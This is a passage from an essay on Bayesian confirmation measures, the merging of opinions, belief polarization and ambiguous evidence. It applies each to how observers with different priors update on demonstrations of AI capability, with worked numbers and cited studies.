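The argument over Z centers on a case that both sides could cite in their favor. *Irrelevant Conjunction* (Crupi and Tentori, 2010) extended the problem of irrelevant additions from evidence that supports a hypothesis to evidence that counts against it. Suppose the believer at 85% watches an AI system fail, and the failure is four times as probable if the system can't do professional mathematics. The believer drops to 59%. A pundit with the same beliefs has also predicted that a coin will land heads, so the pundit's confidence in the two claims together drops from 42.5% to 29.3%. On D, the package loses 13 points and the mathematical claim alone loses 26. On L, the failure counts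 4 to 1 against the mathematical claim but only 1.8 to 1 against the package. On both measures, adding the claim about the coin seems to soften the bad result.

Z avoids this because the failure reduced the believer's confidence in the claim and the pundit's confidence in the package by the same proportion, 31%. Crupi and Tentori count that in Z's favour, but Glass and McCartney reject Z because it violates a condition that requires the result L gives. The failure was equally probable under the claim and under the package. But the package is also false if the system is capable and the coin lands tails, so a failure is less probable if the package is false than if the claim is false. The failure therefore does less to distinguish the package from its denial than to distinguish the claim from its denial.

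Both calculations are correct. Z measures what share of their confidence the pundit should give up, and L measures how well the failure distinguishes the package from everything else. Neither side can win the argument without showing that the other side's question is illegitimate, and people who follow AI have good reason to ask both. Z is still unsuitable for reporting a demonstration to the public, for the same reason as D. Fitelson has since raised a further objection to Z in *A Problem for Confirmation Measure Z* (2021).

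Using several measures therefore suits the forecasting tasks better than relying on any single one. Hájek and Joyce hold that the measures capture "distinct, complementary notions of evidential support", and they apply this to evidence that everybody expected. Such evidence can have little effect on anyone's current beliefs and still have great probative value, because those beliefs would collapse if it turned out to be false. An observer in July 2025 who was 95% sure that an AI would win an Olympiad medal would have changed their beliefs very little on seeing it happen, but could consistently have said that their forecast depended on it.

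Festa and Cevolani (2017), in *Unfolding the Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, strengthen the pluralists' case. They separate universal principles, which every measure that tracks rises in probability must satisfy, from structural ones, which only some satisfy. The law of likelihood is structural, and so is a weaker version that applies only when one hypothesis predicts the evidence better than another and its denial predicts the evidence worse than the other's denial does. Festa and Cevolani constructed a measure that violates the weaker version from intuitions they consider appealing, although many philosophers had thought no reasonable measure could violate it. If even that principle is optional, the idea of confirmation alone cannot determine which measure to use.

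Someone who favours a single measure could fairly object that allowing several lets people choose one after the event to suit their side. An enthusiast could cite the sceptics' small D as a sign of stubbornness, while a sceptic could describe the same update as a near-quadrupling on R. The remedy is to fix the question before the demonstration, as Christiano did when he wrote down what his forecast would be after a medal.

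The dispute also matters less if forecasters publish the likelihood for each date. Given the likelihoods 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, any reader can use their own prior to calculate D, R, L, Z or the KL divergence for whichever forecast they care about. But if observer A announced only that their probability for "before 2030" had risen by 10 points, observer B could not work out that their own should rise by 15.

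## When more demonstrations do not bring opinions together

If observers agree on what each possibility predicts, more evidence should bring them together, however far apart they start. Suppose the sceptic at 2%, the undecided observer at 30% and the believer at 85% watch five independent demonstrations, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each observer's odds grow by a factor of 1,024, and their probabilities rise to 95.4%, 99.8% and 99.98%. The gap between the sceptic and the believer shrinks from 83 points to less than 5. Bayesians often cite this *washing out* of priors when critics object that their method depends on arbitrary starting points. But people who follow AI have seen far more than five demonstrations and still disagree.

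### The convergence theorems

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, trace a strong version of this idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1954 that a Bayesian will eventually learn the truth if they give it some probability at the start and the evidence is informative. Two such people who see the same evidence must therefore end up agreeing.

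In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem about two people who watch the same endless stream of data. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives the theorem's main condition. If one person gives positive probability to everything that the other thinks possible, the other can be certain that their predictions about the rest of the stream will become almost identical. If the condition holds in both directions, both can be certain. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the theorem as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". An observer who gives zero probability to AI systems doing original mathematics is too opinionated in this sense.

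Blackwell and Dubins proved a result about agreement on future data, but observers can agree about future data and still disagree about the hypothesis behind it. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved a version for hypotheses stated in a formal language, but it requires evidence that can eventually distinguish any two situations the language can describe. For observers of AI to agree on a hypothesis, they therefore need open minds and agreement on what each hypothesis predicts, and the hypotheses must predict different results.

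The theorems also don't limit how long agreement can take. An observer who starts with a probability of one in a million needs ten demonstrations, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, just to pass 50%.

### Many successes from one source

The model of a single demonstration used q for the probability that the demonstration is informative. Suppose now that one company gives n demonstrations and that all of them share the same strengths or flaws. Either every one is informative, with probability q, or none is. A capable system succeeds 90% of the time, as before. An incapable one succeeds 10% of the time if the demonstrations are informative and 90% of the time if they aren't. The probabilities of n successes in a row are then

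P(n successes if the capability is present) = 0.9ⁿ

P(n successes if the capability is absent) = q × 0.1ⁿ + (1 − q) × 0.9ⁿ

Dividing the top line by the bottom one gives

likelihood ratio = 1 / (q × (1/9)ⁿ + 1 − q)

As n grows, the (1/9)ⁿ term goes to zero and the ratio approaches but never exceeds 1/(1 − q). The table compares an observer with a prior of 50% and a q of 0.9 to one with a prior of 5% and a q of 0.1.

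| Successes | Ratio if q = 0.9 | Posterior from 50% | Ratio if q = 0.1 | Posterior from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 83% | 1.10 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 9 | 90% | 1.11 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 9.9 | 91% | 1.11 | 5.5% |
| Any larger number | below 10 | 91% | 1.11 | 5.5% |

The trusting observer levels off at 91% and the doubter at 5.5%, however many times the company succeeds. Two successes bring both almost to these limits. After that, nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the demonstrations prove anything, and another success from the same source is as likely if they prove nothing as it is if the capability is real.

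Both observers satisfy the condition in Blackwell and Dubins' theorem, so their predictions merge. After a few successes, both give the next demonstration a 90% chance of succeeding. Even though they now make the same predictions about everything the company will show them, they still differ by 85 points on what the demonstrations mean.

Suppose an outside laboratory then gives the system a problem the company has never seen, and both observers are sure this test is informative. A success multiplies their odds by 9, taking the trusting observer to 99% and the doubter to 34%. A failure divides their odds by 9, taking them to 53% and 0.6%. The gap narrows from 85 points to 64 after a success and to 52 after a failure. Either result brings the observers closer because an incapable system would probably fail the test, whatever flaws the company's demonstrations have.

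If nobody fully trusts a laboratory, its successes can shift opinion only so far. If the doubter gives the laboratory's tests a q of 0.9, successes in them can never multiply the odds by more than 10, and the doubter stops at 37%. Variety therefore matters more than repetition. Even at a q of 0.1, successes in 25 separate demonstrations with unrelated possible flaws would take the doubter from 5% to 35%, while 25 from one company would leave the doubter at 5.5%.

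### Slight doubts about what a result means

A q of 0.1 is a very large doubt, but Acemoglu and colleagues showed that even a tiny doubt can prevent lasting agreement. In their simplest example, two people watch a long series of signals. Each is almost sure how often a given signal appears if a hypothesis is true and how often it appears if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a programmer and a teacher watch an AI system attempt thousands of similar puzzles to learn whether it reasons or just matches patterns. The programmer starts with a one-third probability that it reasons, and expects a reasoning system to solve 80% of the puzzles and a pattern-matcher 20%. The teacher starts at two thirds and expects 70% and 30%. Each is 99% sure that their own rates are right to within a percentage point, and gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the puzzles measure something else, in which case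 any given success rate is equally probable under both hypotheses.

| Result | Programmer | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Before the puzzles | 33% | 67% |
| 16 of 20 solved | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 800 of 1,000 solved | over 99.9% | 67% |

After 20 puzzles they agree. The system has solved 16, which is much closer to the 14 the teacher expected from a reasoning system than to the 6 expected from a pattern-matcher. But after 1,000 puzzles, a system that solves 70% could not reach 80% by luck. The teacher decides that the puzzles must measure something else and returns to the prior of 67%. If the system had solved 70%, the teacher would have become almost certain and the programmer would have returned to 33%. In the long run their estimates are always at least a third apart. Both can foresee this, because each is nearly certain of being the only one who learns the truth.

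Acemoglu and colleagues defend reasoning like the teacher's, in which more successes can lower an estimate, with the example of a university president deciding on a promotion. The head of department has told the president that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there by the candidate would be impressive, but 2,000 would make the president doubt that claim. Similarly, an observer of AI might be impressed by a model that scores 80% on a very hard exam, but suspect leaked answers if it scores 100%.

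In every standard model, some tiny doubt is enough to destroy agreement, but many tiny doubts are not. The effect depends on how an observer distributes the doubt across possible success rates. The teacher treated every unexpected rate as equally probable. With a bell-shaped distribution around 70%, a success rate of 80% would have seemed far more probable from a reasoning system than from a pattern-matcher, and the teacher would have stayed convinced. Acemoglu and colleagues found lasting disagreement when the probability of surprising rates falls off slowly with distance from the expected rate, as in a Pareto distribution, but not when it falls off fast, as in a normal one.

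They also proved that if the doubts are small enough, people's opinions stay close for a long time between the early disagreement and the late one. AI systems change every few months, so nobody watches the same system long enough to reach the late disagreement. Slight doubts about what a demonstration means therefore explain today's disagreements less well than a large doubt about a source.

### The same evidence in opposite directions

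Even the first demonstration can also push two Bayesians' opinions further apart. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) illustrates this with an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two spectators agree that white is winning. The one who thinks Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the one who thinks Smith is playing black concludes that Jones is.

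In an AI case, the disputed background fact might be a company's motives. Imagine that some company announces that its new model is too good at hacking to release widely, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and that two observers both give a 50% probability to the hypothesis that the model is a big advance in hacking. They also agree on how probable a restricted release is in each situation:

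| | Candid company | Publicity-seeking company |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a big advance | 80% | 20% |
| The model is ordinary | 10% | 50% |

The table assumes that a publicity-seeking company would rush a strong model to market and hold back an ordinary one to make it seem impressive. An observer who is 90% sure that the company is candid gives the announcement a probability of 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%, if the model is a big advance, and 14% if it is ordinary. The ratio is 5.3, which raises this observer's belief in a big advance from 50% to 84%. For an observer who is only 10% sure that the company is candid, the probabilities are 26% and 46%, a ratio of 0.57, and belief in a big advance falls from 50% to 36%. The announcement moves the two observers in opposite directions even though they agree on every number in the table. They could settle most of the dispute by finding out whether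 the company's earlier announcements had held up.

Mixed evidence can have the same effect. Jern and colleagues built a model to explain a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies and both grew more confident. Their numbers can also be applied to an AI capability. An enthusiast thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI has the capability, but only a 20% chance that most experts believe it does. A sceptic reverses these probabilities. Both assume that an evaluation reaches the right answer 90% of the time if expert opinion is right, but only half the time if expert opinion is wrong, because the evaluators' bias then pulls against the facts.

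Then one evaluation finds the capability and another doesn't. The probability of this particular split is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, if they are wrong. The split therefore makes both observers more confident that the experts are wrong, as they already believed. The enthusiast's credence in the capability rises to 87.7%, and the sceptic's falls to 12.3%.

Jern and colleagues also showed that two people who agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis must move in the same direction, whatever their priors. People can move in opposite directions only if some other fact, such as a company's motives, affects the evidence other than through the hypothesis. When Jern and colleagues simulated such situations with randomly chosen probabilities, the two people moved further apart in 5% to 12% of cases. They do not claim that this effect explains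 what the participants in 1979 did.

Even endless evidence may not bring opinions together, as Nielsen and Stewart (2021) show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Danenberg (2025) finds in *Bayesian Polarization* that public evidence can drive people towards opposite extremes on several issues at once while making each person's views more consistent across those issues. But a standard Bayesian can't know beforehand which way their own opinion will move. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that this holds even in cases like those of Jern and colleagues, because of the averaging rule.

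### Why Aumann's theorem does not force agreement

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people cannot "agree to disagree". If they have the same prior and their posteriors are *common knowledge*, the posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the numbers, both know that both know them, and so on. Two informed people can still argue about AI for years without being irrational or dishonest, because they may have different priors or their posteriors may not be common knowledge.

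The theorem does apply when the disagreement comes from different information. Suppose two colleagues both start at 30%. One sees a success with a likelihood ratio of 4 and moves to 63%, while the other sees an independent failure with a ratio of 1/4 and moves to 10%. When they share their new estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The two ratios cancel, so both return to 30%.

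But the proof depends on the shared prior. If it is common knowledge that one person's posterior is 63%, that person must have a posterior of 63% in every situation that the two people's common knowledge does not rule out, so the average over those situations is also 63%. The same argument applies to the other person's posterior. The two averages cover the same situations, so they must be equal if both people weight the situations in the same way. People with different priors weight them differently, so the proof fails.

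The sceptic and the believer could therefore share everything they know and stay at 7.5% and 95.8%. If they have seen different demonstrations, each can still learn from the other. Dividing the other's posterior odds by the other's prior odds gives the likelihood ratio of the evidence they haven't seen, and each can then multiply their own odds by that ratio. They would then agree on the total weight of the evidence, measured by L, but still disagree about how probable the hypothesis is.

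Economists often defend the assumption of a common prior by saying that long shared experience will produce one. The results of Acemoglu and colleagues weaken that defence, because people can share a long experience and still draw different conclusions from it.

### Do people simply update too little?

All these explanations treat the observers as rational. A simpler explanation is that people update less on evidence than Bayes' theorem requires. Psychologists call this *conservatism* and have found it in many experiments since the 1960s.

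Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, ran an experiment with 240 American adults and a simulated AI assistant. Each participant did ten rounds of three tasks, in varying order. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to rely on the assistant, saw whether it was right, and then estimated the chance that it would be right next time.

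Before each task, participants also said what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Their replies show how firmly they hold their starting opinions. Someone at 50% who would go to 60% after a right answer and 40% after a wrong one is as sure of that opinion as if they had already seen four answers, two right and two wrong. By Bayes' theorem, this person should be at 60% after one right answer and 67% after two.

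Participants moved in the right direction but only 52% as far as this standard required. The figure was between 47% and 49% when Biswas and colleagues relaxed their rules for excluding inconsistent answers. Strong priors can't explain the shortfall, because the standard already accounted for the strength of each person's prior.

Participants also carried opinions from one task to the next. If someone ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher, they began the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as an error, since the assistant's accuracy at grammar had no bearing on its accuracy with pictures. That seems too strict, because participants didn't know how the researchers had set the accuracies and could reasonably expect an assistant that does well at one task to do better at another.

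In *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), the same researchers looked more closely at the data and found that the average combines two kinds of response. In 67.3% of the 7,200 rounds, the participant's estimate did not change at all. When it did change, it moved about 95% as far as the Bayesian standard required. That figure overstates how well participants updated, because it leaves out the rounds in which they should have changed their estimate and didn't. But it suggests that people often ignore one result and respond fully to another, rather than making half the required update each time.

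An unchanged answer might also mean that the participant's opinion shifted by two points and they didn't bother to move the slider. That explanation is less plausible for the people who never changed an estimate in 30 rounds, because the assistant's results were as far from their expectations as from other people's. At the start of each task, both groups' estimates were about 30 points from the truth on average. By the end, the average error was 21 points for people who had changed an estimate at least once and still 30 points for those who never had.

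*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) found a different departure from Bayes' theorem in an experiment on advice. In the experiment, 377 Americans saw photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then labeled each person "more likely" over or under 21, and participants could revise their answers. The 60,252 pairs of answers show how people weigh a source whose reliability they must guess, although the answers are about the faces and not the AI's accuracy.

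Participants who were almost certain and whom the AI contradicted moved further than those near the middle of the scale. If the AI's advice had a fixed likelihood ratio, people near the middle should have moved most in percentage points, and those near 0% or 100% very little. When the AI agreed with a confident participant, the average answer hardly changed. Kovach and colleagues found the same pattern among participants who were given details of the AI's accuracy. People seem to have moved too much when they were confident and contradicted, so simple conservatism does not explain the pattern. These participants may have been less certain than they said.

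Kovach and colleagues note that Bayesian updating has no single correct answer when people don't know how reliable a source is. This applies to most public demonstrations of AI. A person who barely moves after an impressive result might be updating too little, or might have a low q.

### Telling inertia from rational persistence

The two explanations become easier to separate over time. Suppose the sceptic at 2% counts every demonstration with a ratio of 4 as if it had a ratio of 2, which is half as many bits. Ten independent demonstrations would still take them to 95%, so slow updating delays agreement but does not prevent it. The doubter with a q of 0.1 updates a little after a company's first success and then stops, but will update again when a different kind of evidence arrives. Someone whose opinion does not change after tests from several unrelated sources is probably not updating properly,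 unless they can name a flaw that all the tests share.

Forecasts of the next result provide a quicker check. The doubter with a q of 0.1 gives the company's first demonstration an 82% chance of success, and a few successes raise this to 90%. Their disbelief in the capability is consistent with the record because they expected the successes. An observer who keeps wrongly predicting that the next demonstration will fail can't defend their disbelief this way. A rational doubter should also react more to a failure than to a success, so a person who ignores both shows inertia.

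The method of Biswas and colleagues also works outside the laboratory. Someone can write down what they would believe after a success and after a failure, as Christiano did before the Mathematical Olympiad, and compare this with what they believe afterwards. If they wrote that a success would move them from 5% to 20%, but it moved them only to 6%, they need to say what they have since learned about the demonstration. If they wrote 5.5%, they have persisted rationally by their own standard, although others can still question the q behind it.

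### When dependence on priors is a fault

Scientists regularly work with too little data to eliminate the influence of their priors. Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, studied how physicists handle this problem when they study gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. Physicists first detected one directly in 2015 and have since observed nearly 300 more. They use Bayesian methods to estimate the masses and spins of the objects that collided.

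At first, physicists studying collisions between black holes had almost no idea what values to expect, so they spread their priors nearly evenly over the possible ones. They said so openly and recalculated the results with other priors to see which conclusions changed. Estimates of spin and of the ratio between the two masses depended heavily on the prior. Once physicists had a catalogue of collisions, they used the whole population to set the prior for each one, which changed some conclusions a great deal. For one collision, observed in July 2017, a mass estimate fell from 45 to 38 times the mass of the sun, and a spin of zero, which the earlier analysis had ruled out, became possible again.

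The prior was spread evenly but still had a considerable influence on later updating. This fits the general argument in Norton's *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that no prior is neutral in the sense of having little such influence.

Linnemann and Wüthrich conclude that the more a result depends on the prior, the better justified the prior must be. If the prior rests on solid data, even a small rise in probability can count as confirmation. If the prior is a guess and the posterior changes when the guess does, even a large rise is only a reason to investigate further. This is a stricter use of "confirmation" than the relevance sense. It works best as a rule for reporting, where a researcher who gives a posterior should also say how much it would change under other reasonable priors.

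They apply the rule to a case that closely resembles repeated AI demonstrations. Nobody can detect the faint radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted from black holes, but physicists have looked for its equivalent in water tanks and ultracold gases, which obey similar equations. These experiments are evidence about black holes only if an assumption X holds, namely that unknown physics at very high energies doesn't disturb the radiation. With M for the claim that the standard model of black holes is adequate, the greatest possible rise from any number of successful experiments is

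greatest rise in P(M) = P(not-X) × (P(M given X) − P(M given not-X))

In the AI version of this argument, benchmark tests take the place of the water tanks, M is "AI systems can do most office work" and X is "skill on tests carries over to real work". An observer who gives X a probability of 50%, and M 60% if X is true and 20% if it isn't, starts with M at 40%. Perfect scores on every test would raise that by at most 0.5 × 40 = 20 points, to 60%. Someone who thinks M is equally probable with or without X would not move. Linnemann and Wüthrich object that physicists have only theoretical arguments for the difference between P(M given X) and P(M given not-X), so their experiments don't yet confirm Hawking's prediction. The corresponding difference for AI is easier to study, because researchers can compare test scores with performance in real jobs.

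Observers of AI can set some priors from a catalogue of past cases, as the physicists do. Someone who guessed that a tenth of the results in a release like OpenAI's in October would contain serious errors can now use the observed 2% instead, at least for errors that come to light quickly. A company's record of announcements that held up can likewise replace a guess about its candour. But there is no catalogue of civilisations that built advanced AI, so the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration could not set their priors for catastrophe this way. By Linnemann and Wüthrich's standard, therefore, neither group's forecast is a confirmed result.

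## When it is unclear what the evidence supports

An observer with a q of 0.1 distrusts a company's demonstrations, but still knows that a success has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and knows how to apply it. Many observers are also unsure of their own reading of the evidence. Suppose a mathematician spends an hour looking for a mistake in an AI system's proof, which no computer has checked, and finds none. Her confidence in the proof should rise, but she can't tell by how much. If the proof contains a mistake that she should have noticed, the evidence warrants less confidence than she has.

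Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, calls evidence *ambiguous* when it is rational to be unsure what probability the evidence warrants. Evidence can be weak without being ambiguous. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an experimenter draws from urn A, which holds one black and one red marble, or urn B, which holds two red ones. A red marble is weak evidence for urn B, because it raises the probability only from 50% to 67%, but it is not ambiguous, because anyone who can do the calculation knows that 67% is right.

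For comparison, suppose people have seven seconds to estimate the probability that an English word fits P?A?ET, where each question mark is a missing letter. Someone who thinks of "planet" knows they should be certain, but someone who thinks of nothing doesn't know whether to say 30% or 60%, because they may have missed something obvious.

### How ambiguous evidence moves opinions in a predictable direction

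In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst imagines that an experimenter tosses a coin and shows a person called Haley a string of letters. If the coin lands heads, some word completes the string, and if it lands tails, no word does. Haley starts out 50% confident that there is a word, and if there is one, she finds it half the time.

| Case | Chance | Haley's probability for a word, standard Bayesian | Haley's probability for a word, Dorst |
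|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| There is a word and she misses it | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| She finds the word | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

In the standard account, Haley learns only whether her search succeeded. If it fails, her probability that there is a word should be 33%, and her expected posterior equals her prior. Dorst adds that some strings look more like words than others, and that Haley's judgement can respond to this even if she is unsure how word-like a string is. When she finds nothing, her probability should be 67% if there is a word and 33% if there isn't, and she should be unsure which is right. Before she sees the string, she can therefore expect her probability to rise by 8 percentage points on average.

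This violates the rule that posteriors average to the prior, but the proof of that rule assumes people always know what they have learned. Haley doesn't, because she can't be sure whether the string looked word-like.

Dorst counts an update as rational if the person, before updating, should be at least as happy to let their later self make decisions as to decide now. He uses a result that this is equivalent to expecting the later self to be at least as accurate. Haley's update passes this test easily, since her expected squared error is 0.08 under Dorst's account, compared with 0.17 under the standard account and 0.25 if she stays at 50%. Dorst proves that if evidence is never ambiguous, an update passes the test exactly when it obeys the averaging rule. If the evidence is ambiguous, an update can pass the test and break the rule.

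An average rise of 8 points is too small for Haley to predict much about any single puzzle. But if she does 100 puzzles, each with its own coin, she will typically find 25 words, miss 25 and face 50 strings with no answer, so her probabilities of heads will average 58%. At the start she is 46% sure that more than half the coins will land heads, and she can already predict that she will end up about 97% sure. Someone who sees a completable string only when the coin lands tails can likewise predict ending up below 2%.

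Dorst has to relax his standard here, because nobody should defer completely to a later self they expect to be 97% sure of something that has a 46% chance. He requires only that each step improve a person's expected accuracy on the question they care about, and he lets Haley forget each string after she has answered. She then can't reconsider whether it looked like a word, so she keeps her estimate. Each puzzle seems worth doing when she comes to it, although she would have refused the whole series at the start.

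Looking for flaws in a demonstration works the same way. Suppose a sceptic examines 100 impressive AI results, half of which have a serious hidden flaw, and finds half of the flaws. By the same arithmetic, the sceptic ends up thinking that about 58 of the results are flawed. An enthusiast who examines 100 articles debunking AI results ends up thinking that about 58 of the articles are flawed. Both now judge the individual items more accurately, but their views on AI have moved in opposite directions.

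### Dorst's experiment

Dorst recruited 250 people online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. The rest each received evidence about four coin tosses, either from word puzzles or from marbles drawn from urns. The evidence from the urns was sometimes weak but never ambiguous. With both kinds of evidence, one group could get conclusive evidence only for heads and the other only for tails. The table gives each group's average final confidence that the coin had landed heads.

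| | Word puzzles | Marbles |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive evidence possible only for heads | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| Conclusive evidence possible only for tails | 36.3% | 48.1% |
| Gap | 21.4 points | 6.5 points |

The gap was more than three times as large for the puzzles, so weak evidence alone does not explain the drift. The groups also became more accurate as they moved apart, with the squared error of their average answers falling from 0.25 to 0.17.

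The evidence for Dorst's explanation of the drift is weaker. His model implies that people who find no word should be more confident that there is one when there actually is. Among participants who said they had found nothing, average confidence was 42% when there was a word and 39% when there wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many people who claimed to have found a word were far from certain of it, so Dorst tried counting only those who reported 100% confidence as having found one. The averages for the rest were then 52% and 45%, a significant difference, but he had not planned this comparison in advance. The experiment also shows only that Dorst could predict the drift, not that the participants could have predicted their own.

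### Objections to Dorst

The LessWrong post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard account. If Haley observes that something looks word-like, she can have a prior for that observation and update on it in the usual way, and the averaging rule will hold. If she doesn't observe it, it can't guide her. The post therefore attributes the ambiguity to Haley's incomplete prior, not to the evidence. According to the post, real people's beliefs do drift predictably, but this is a sign that their reasoning has gone wrong somewhere.

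Dorst replies that a person can be sensitive to a signal without being sure which signal they received, just as a person can be humble without knowing it. In his simple model, it seems Haley could resolve her doubt by looking at her own probability, because when she doesn't find a word, she reaches 67% only if there is one to find. Dorst answers that knowing your own probability is different from knowing that it is the rational one.

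A commenter on the post proposes that a trader could profit from Haley by buying a bet on heads from her at 50 cents before the search and a bet on tails afterwards, at whatever price matches her new opinion. Together the bets always pay $1, and in Dorst's model they cost about 92 cents on average. Dorst's proof that nobody can exploit Haley covers only bets with fixed terms, so it doesn't rule this out. The trader would lose money on half the puzzles but almost certainly profit over many.

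The trader profits because Haley's later answers are biased upwards, even though they are more accurate than her 50%. If she corrected for the bias by taking 11 points off her answer whenever she found no word, her expected squared error would fall from 0.083 to 0.074. Dorst would say that after each search her probability looks right to her, so lowering it seems to make her less accurate. That is a reasonable defence for someone who never learns the answers, but a forecaster who keeps score can see the bias in the record and would then have trouble defending it as rational.

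### Extra scrutiny for unwelcome evidence

Thomas Kelly gave an earlier defence of people who grow further apart after reading the same mixed evidence. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), he considers two people who disagree about whether capital punishment deters murder, each of whom examines unwelcome evidence more closely. Kelly thinks this is reasonable because time is limited and a surprising result deserves more of it. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) describes how he contrasts this with *Kripkean dogmatism*, in which a person reflexively dismisses contrary evidence.

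Suppose one evaluation finds that AI systems have some capability, another finds that they don't, and the two results cancel out. A sceptic studies the favourable evaluation, finds a serious flaw and lowers their probability that the systems have the capability. A believer finds a flaw in the unfavourable one and raises theirs. They now have different evidence, because each knows about a flaw that the other doesn't. If they told each other, much of the new gap between their probabilities would close.

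Dorst reports Kelly's condition that this works only for people who don't realise they are being selective. Suppose half of all evaluations have a hidden flaw that makes their result a coin toss, sound ones are right 80% of the time, and a careful search finds half the flaws. An observer at 50% who searches only the favourable evaluation has a 27% chance of finding a flaw, which should take them down to 35%. If they find nothing, they should rise to 56%, because the evaluation is now more likely to be sound. The average is still 50%. An observer who drops to 35% after finding a flaw but stays at 50% after finding none will drift down by about 4 points, on average, with each pair of evaluations.

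Dorst disagrees with Kelly because he thinks the drift can be rational even for people who know they are selective. Failing to find a flaw is ambiguous evidence, like failing to find a word. People are also better at finding flaws in arguments they oppose, so they can reasonably expect to learn more by examining those. He simulated two groups that started at 50% and always examined the study they expected to make them most accurate. Each group was better at finding flaws in studies on a different side, and the groups ended at averages of 60% and 39%. The simulation shows that a preference for accuracy can produce this result, but Dorst assumed the difference in skill.

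Dorst also cites experiments in which people still favoured their own side when told to be accurate or unbiased, but stopped when they were led to examine both sides equally. A sceptic who spends an evening looking for faults in a company's demonstration should therefore spend as long looking for faults in the article that debunks it.

### Remembering the interpretation instead of the evidence

People's beliefs can also diverge without anyone examining the evidence closely, because of what they remember. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models people who see a series of signals, some clear and some open to interpretation. Under its simplest rule, people read each unclear signal as supporting whatever already seems more likely, then remember only that reading. People who remembered the signals in full would ignore the unclear ones,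 which in this model are equally common whatever the truth is.

The table applies their example to AI. An optimist and a pessimist start out 75% and 25% confident that AI systems have some capability. Both see the same results, and each clear result has a likelihood ratio of 2 or 1/2.

| Result | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 75% | 25% |
| Success | 86% | 40% |
| Unclear | 92% | 25% |
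| Unclear | 96% | 14% |
| Failure | 92% | 8% |
| Success | 96% | 14% |
| Unclear | 98% | 8% |
| Success | 99% | 14% |

The clear results are three successes and one failure. If both observers had ignored the unclear results, the optimist would have ended at 92% and the pessimist at 57%. Instead, the pessimist ends lower than they started because they remember the three unclear results as failures.

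More evidence doesn't solve the problem if enough of it is unclear. Suppose clear signals are right two thirds of the time, and people count each unclear signal as support for what they already believe. If more than a quarter of the signals are unclear, two people can end up certain of opposite conclusions. In another version of the model, every signal is a noisy measurement, and people pull each one towards what they already believe. Their opinions settle, but in the wrong place. If the prior is as precise as a single measurement, it still has half the weight after endless evidence, and the first measurement has a sixth.

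Fryer and colleagues tested the idea on 608 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks. Participants read six summaries of real research on whether human activity causes rising temperatures, and six on whether the death penalty deters murder. They rated each summary from −8 to 8 and gave their own opinion on the same scale before and after reading. Prior opinions influenced the ratings, and the difference between the most extreme priors corresponded to a difference of 0.8 standard deviations in ratings.

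The average rating was close to zero, so someone who combined the summaries with their prior should have finished no further from zero than they began. Yet 23% finished further away on climate change, 31% on the death penalty, and 46% on at least one topic. When distance is measured from the group's average final opinion instead, 55% moved away on at least one topic. These shares are likely to be too high, because some of these people would probably have given a more extreme answer the second time without reading anything.

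Fryer and colleagues concede that no experiment can rule out Bayesian updating by people with richer background beliefs. They also found that people seemed to shift their interpretation of the summaries they agreed with towards their priors, but not of the ones they disagreed with, which their model does not predict. *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, by Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton, provides other evidence for the basic mistake. People who were asked to judge which of two causes had produced an effect, and then to update their view of both causes, made a similar error of using the prior twice.

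When it is unclear what a demonstration shows, observers can record what happened instead of a verdict. An enthusiast might remember the Erdős problems that a model and a mathematician solved together as AI successes, and a sceptic as human ones. If both wrote down "solved, with an unknown amount of human help", they could revise their interpretations when they learned more.

### One right response or several

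After the same demonstration, the sceptic ended at 7.5% and the believer at 95.8%. Whether both could be rational depends partly on the dispute between permissive and impermissive Bayesians. The general forms of these positions are *permissivism*, the view that a body of evidence can warrant more than one probability because reasonable people weigh it by different standards, and *uniqueness*, the view that it warrants exactly one.

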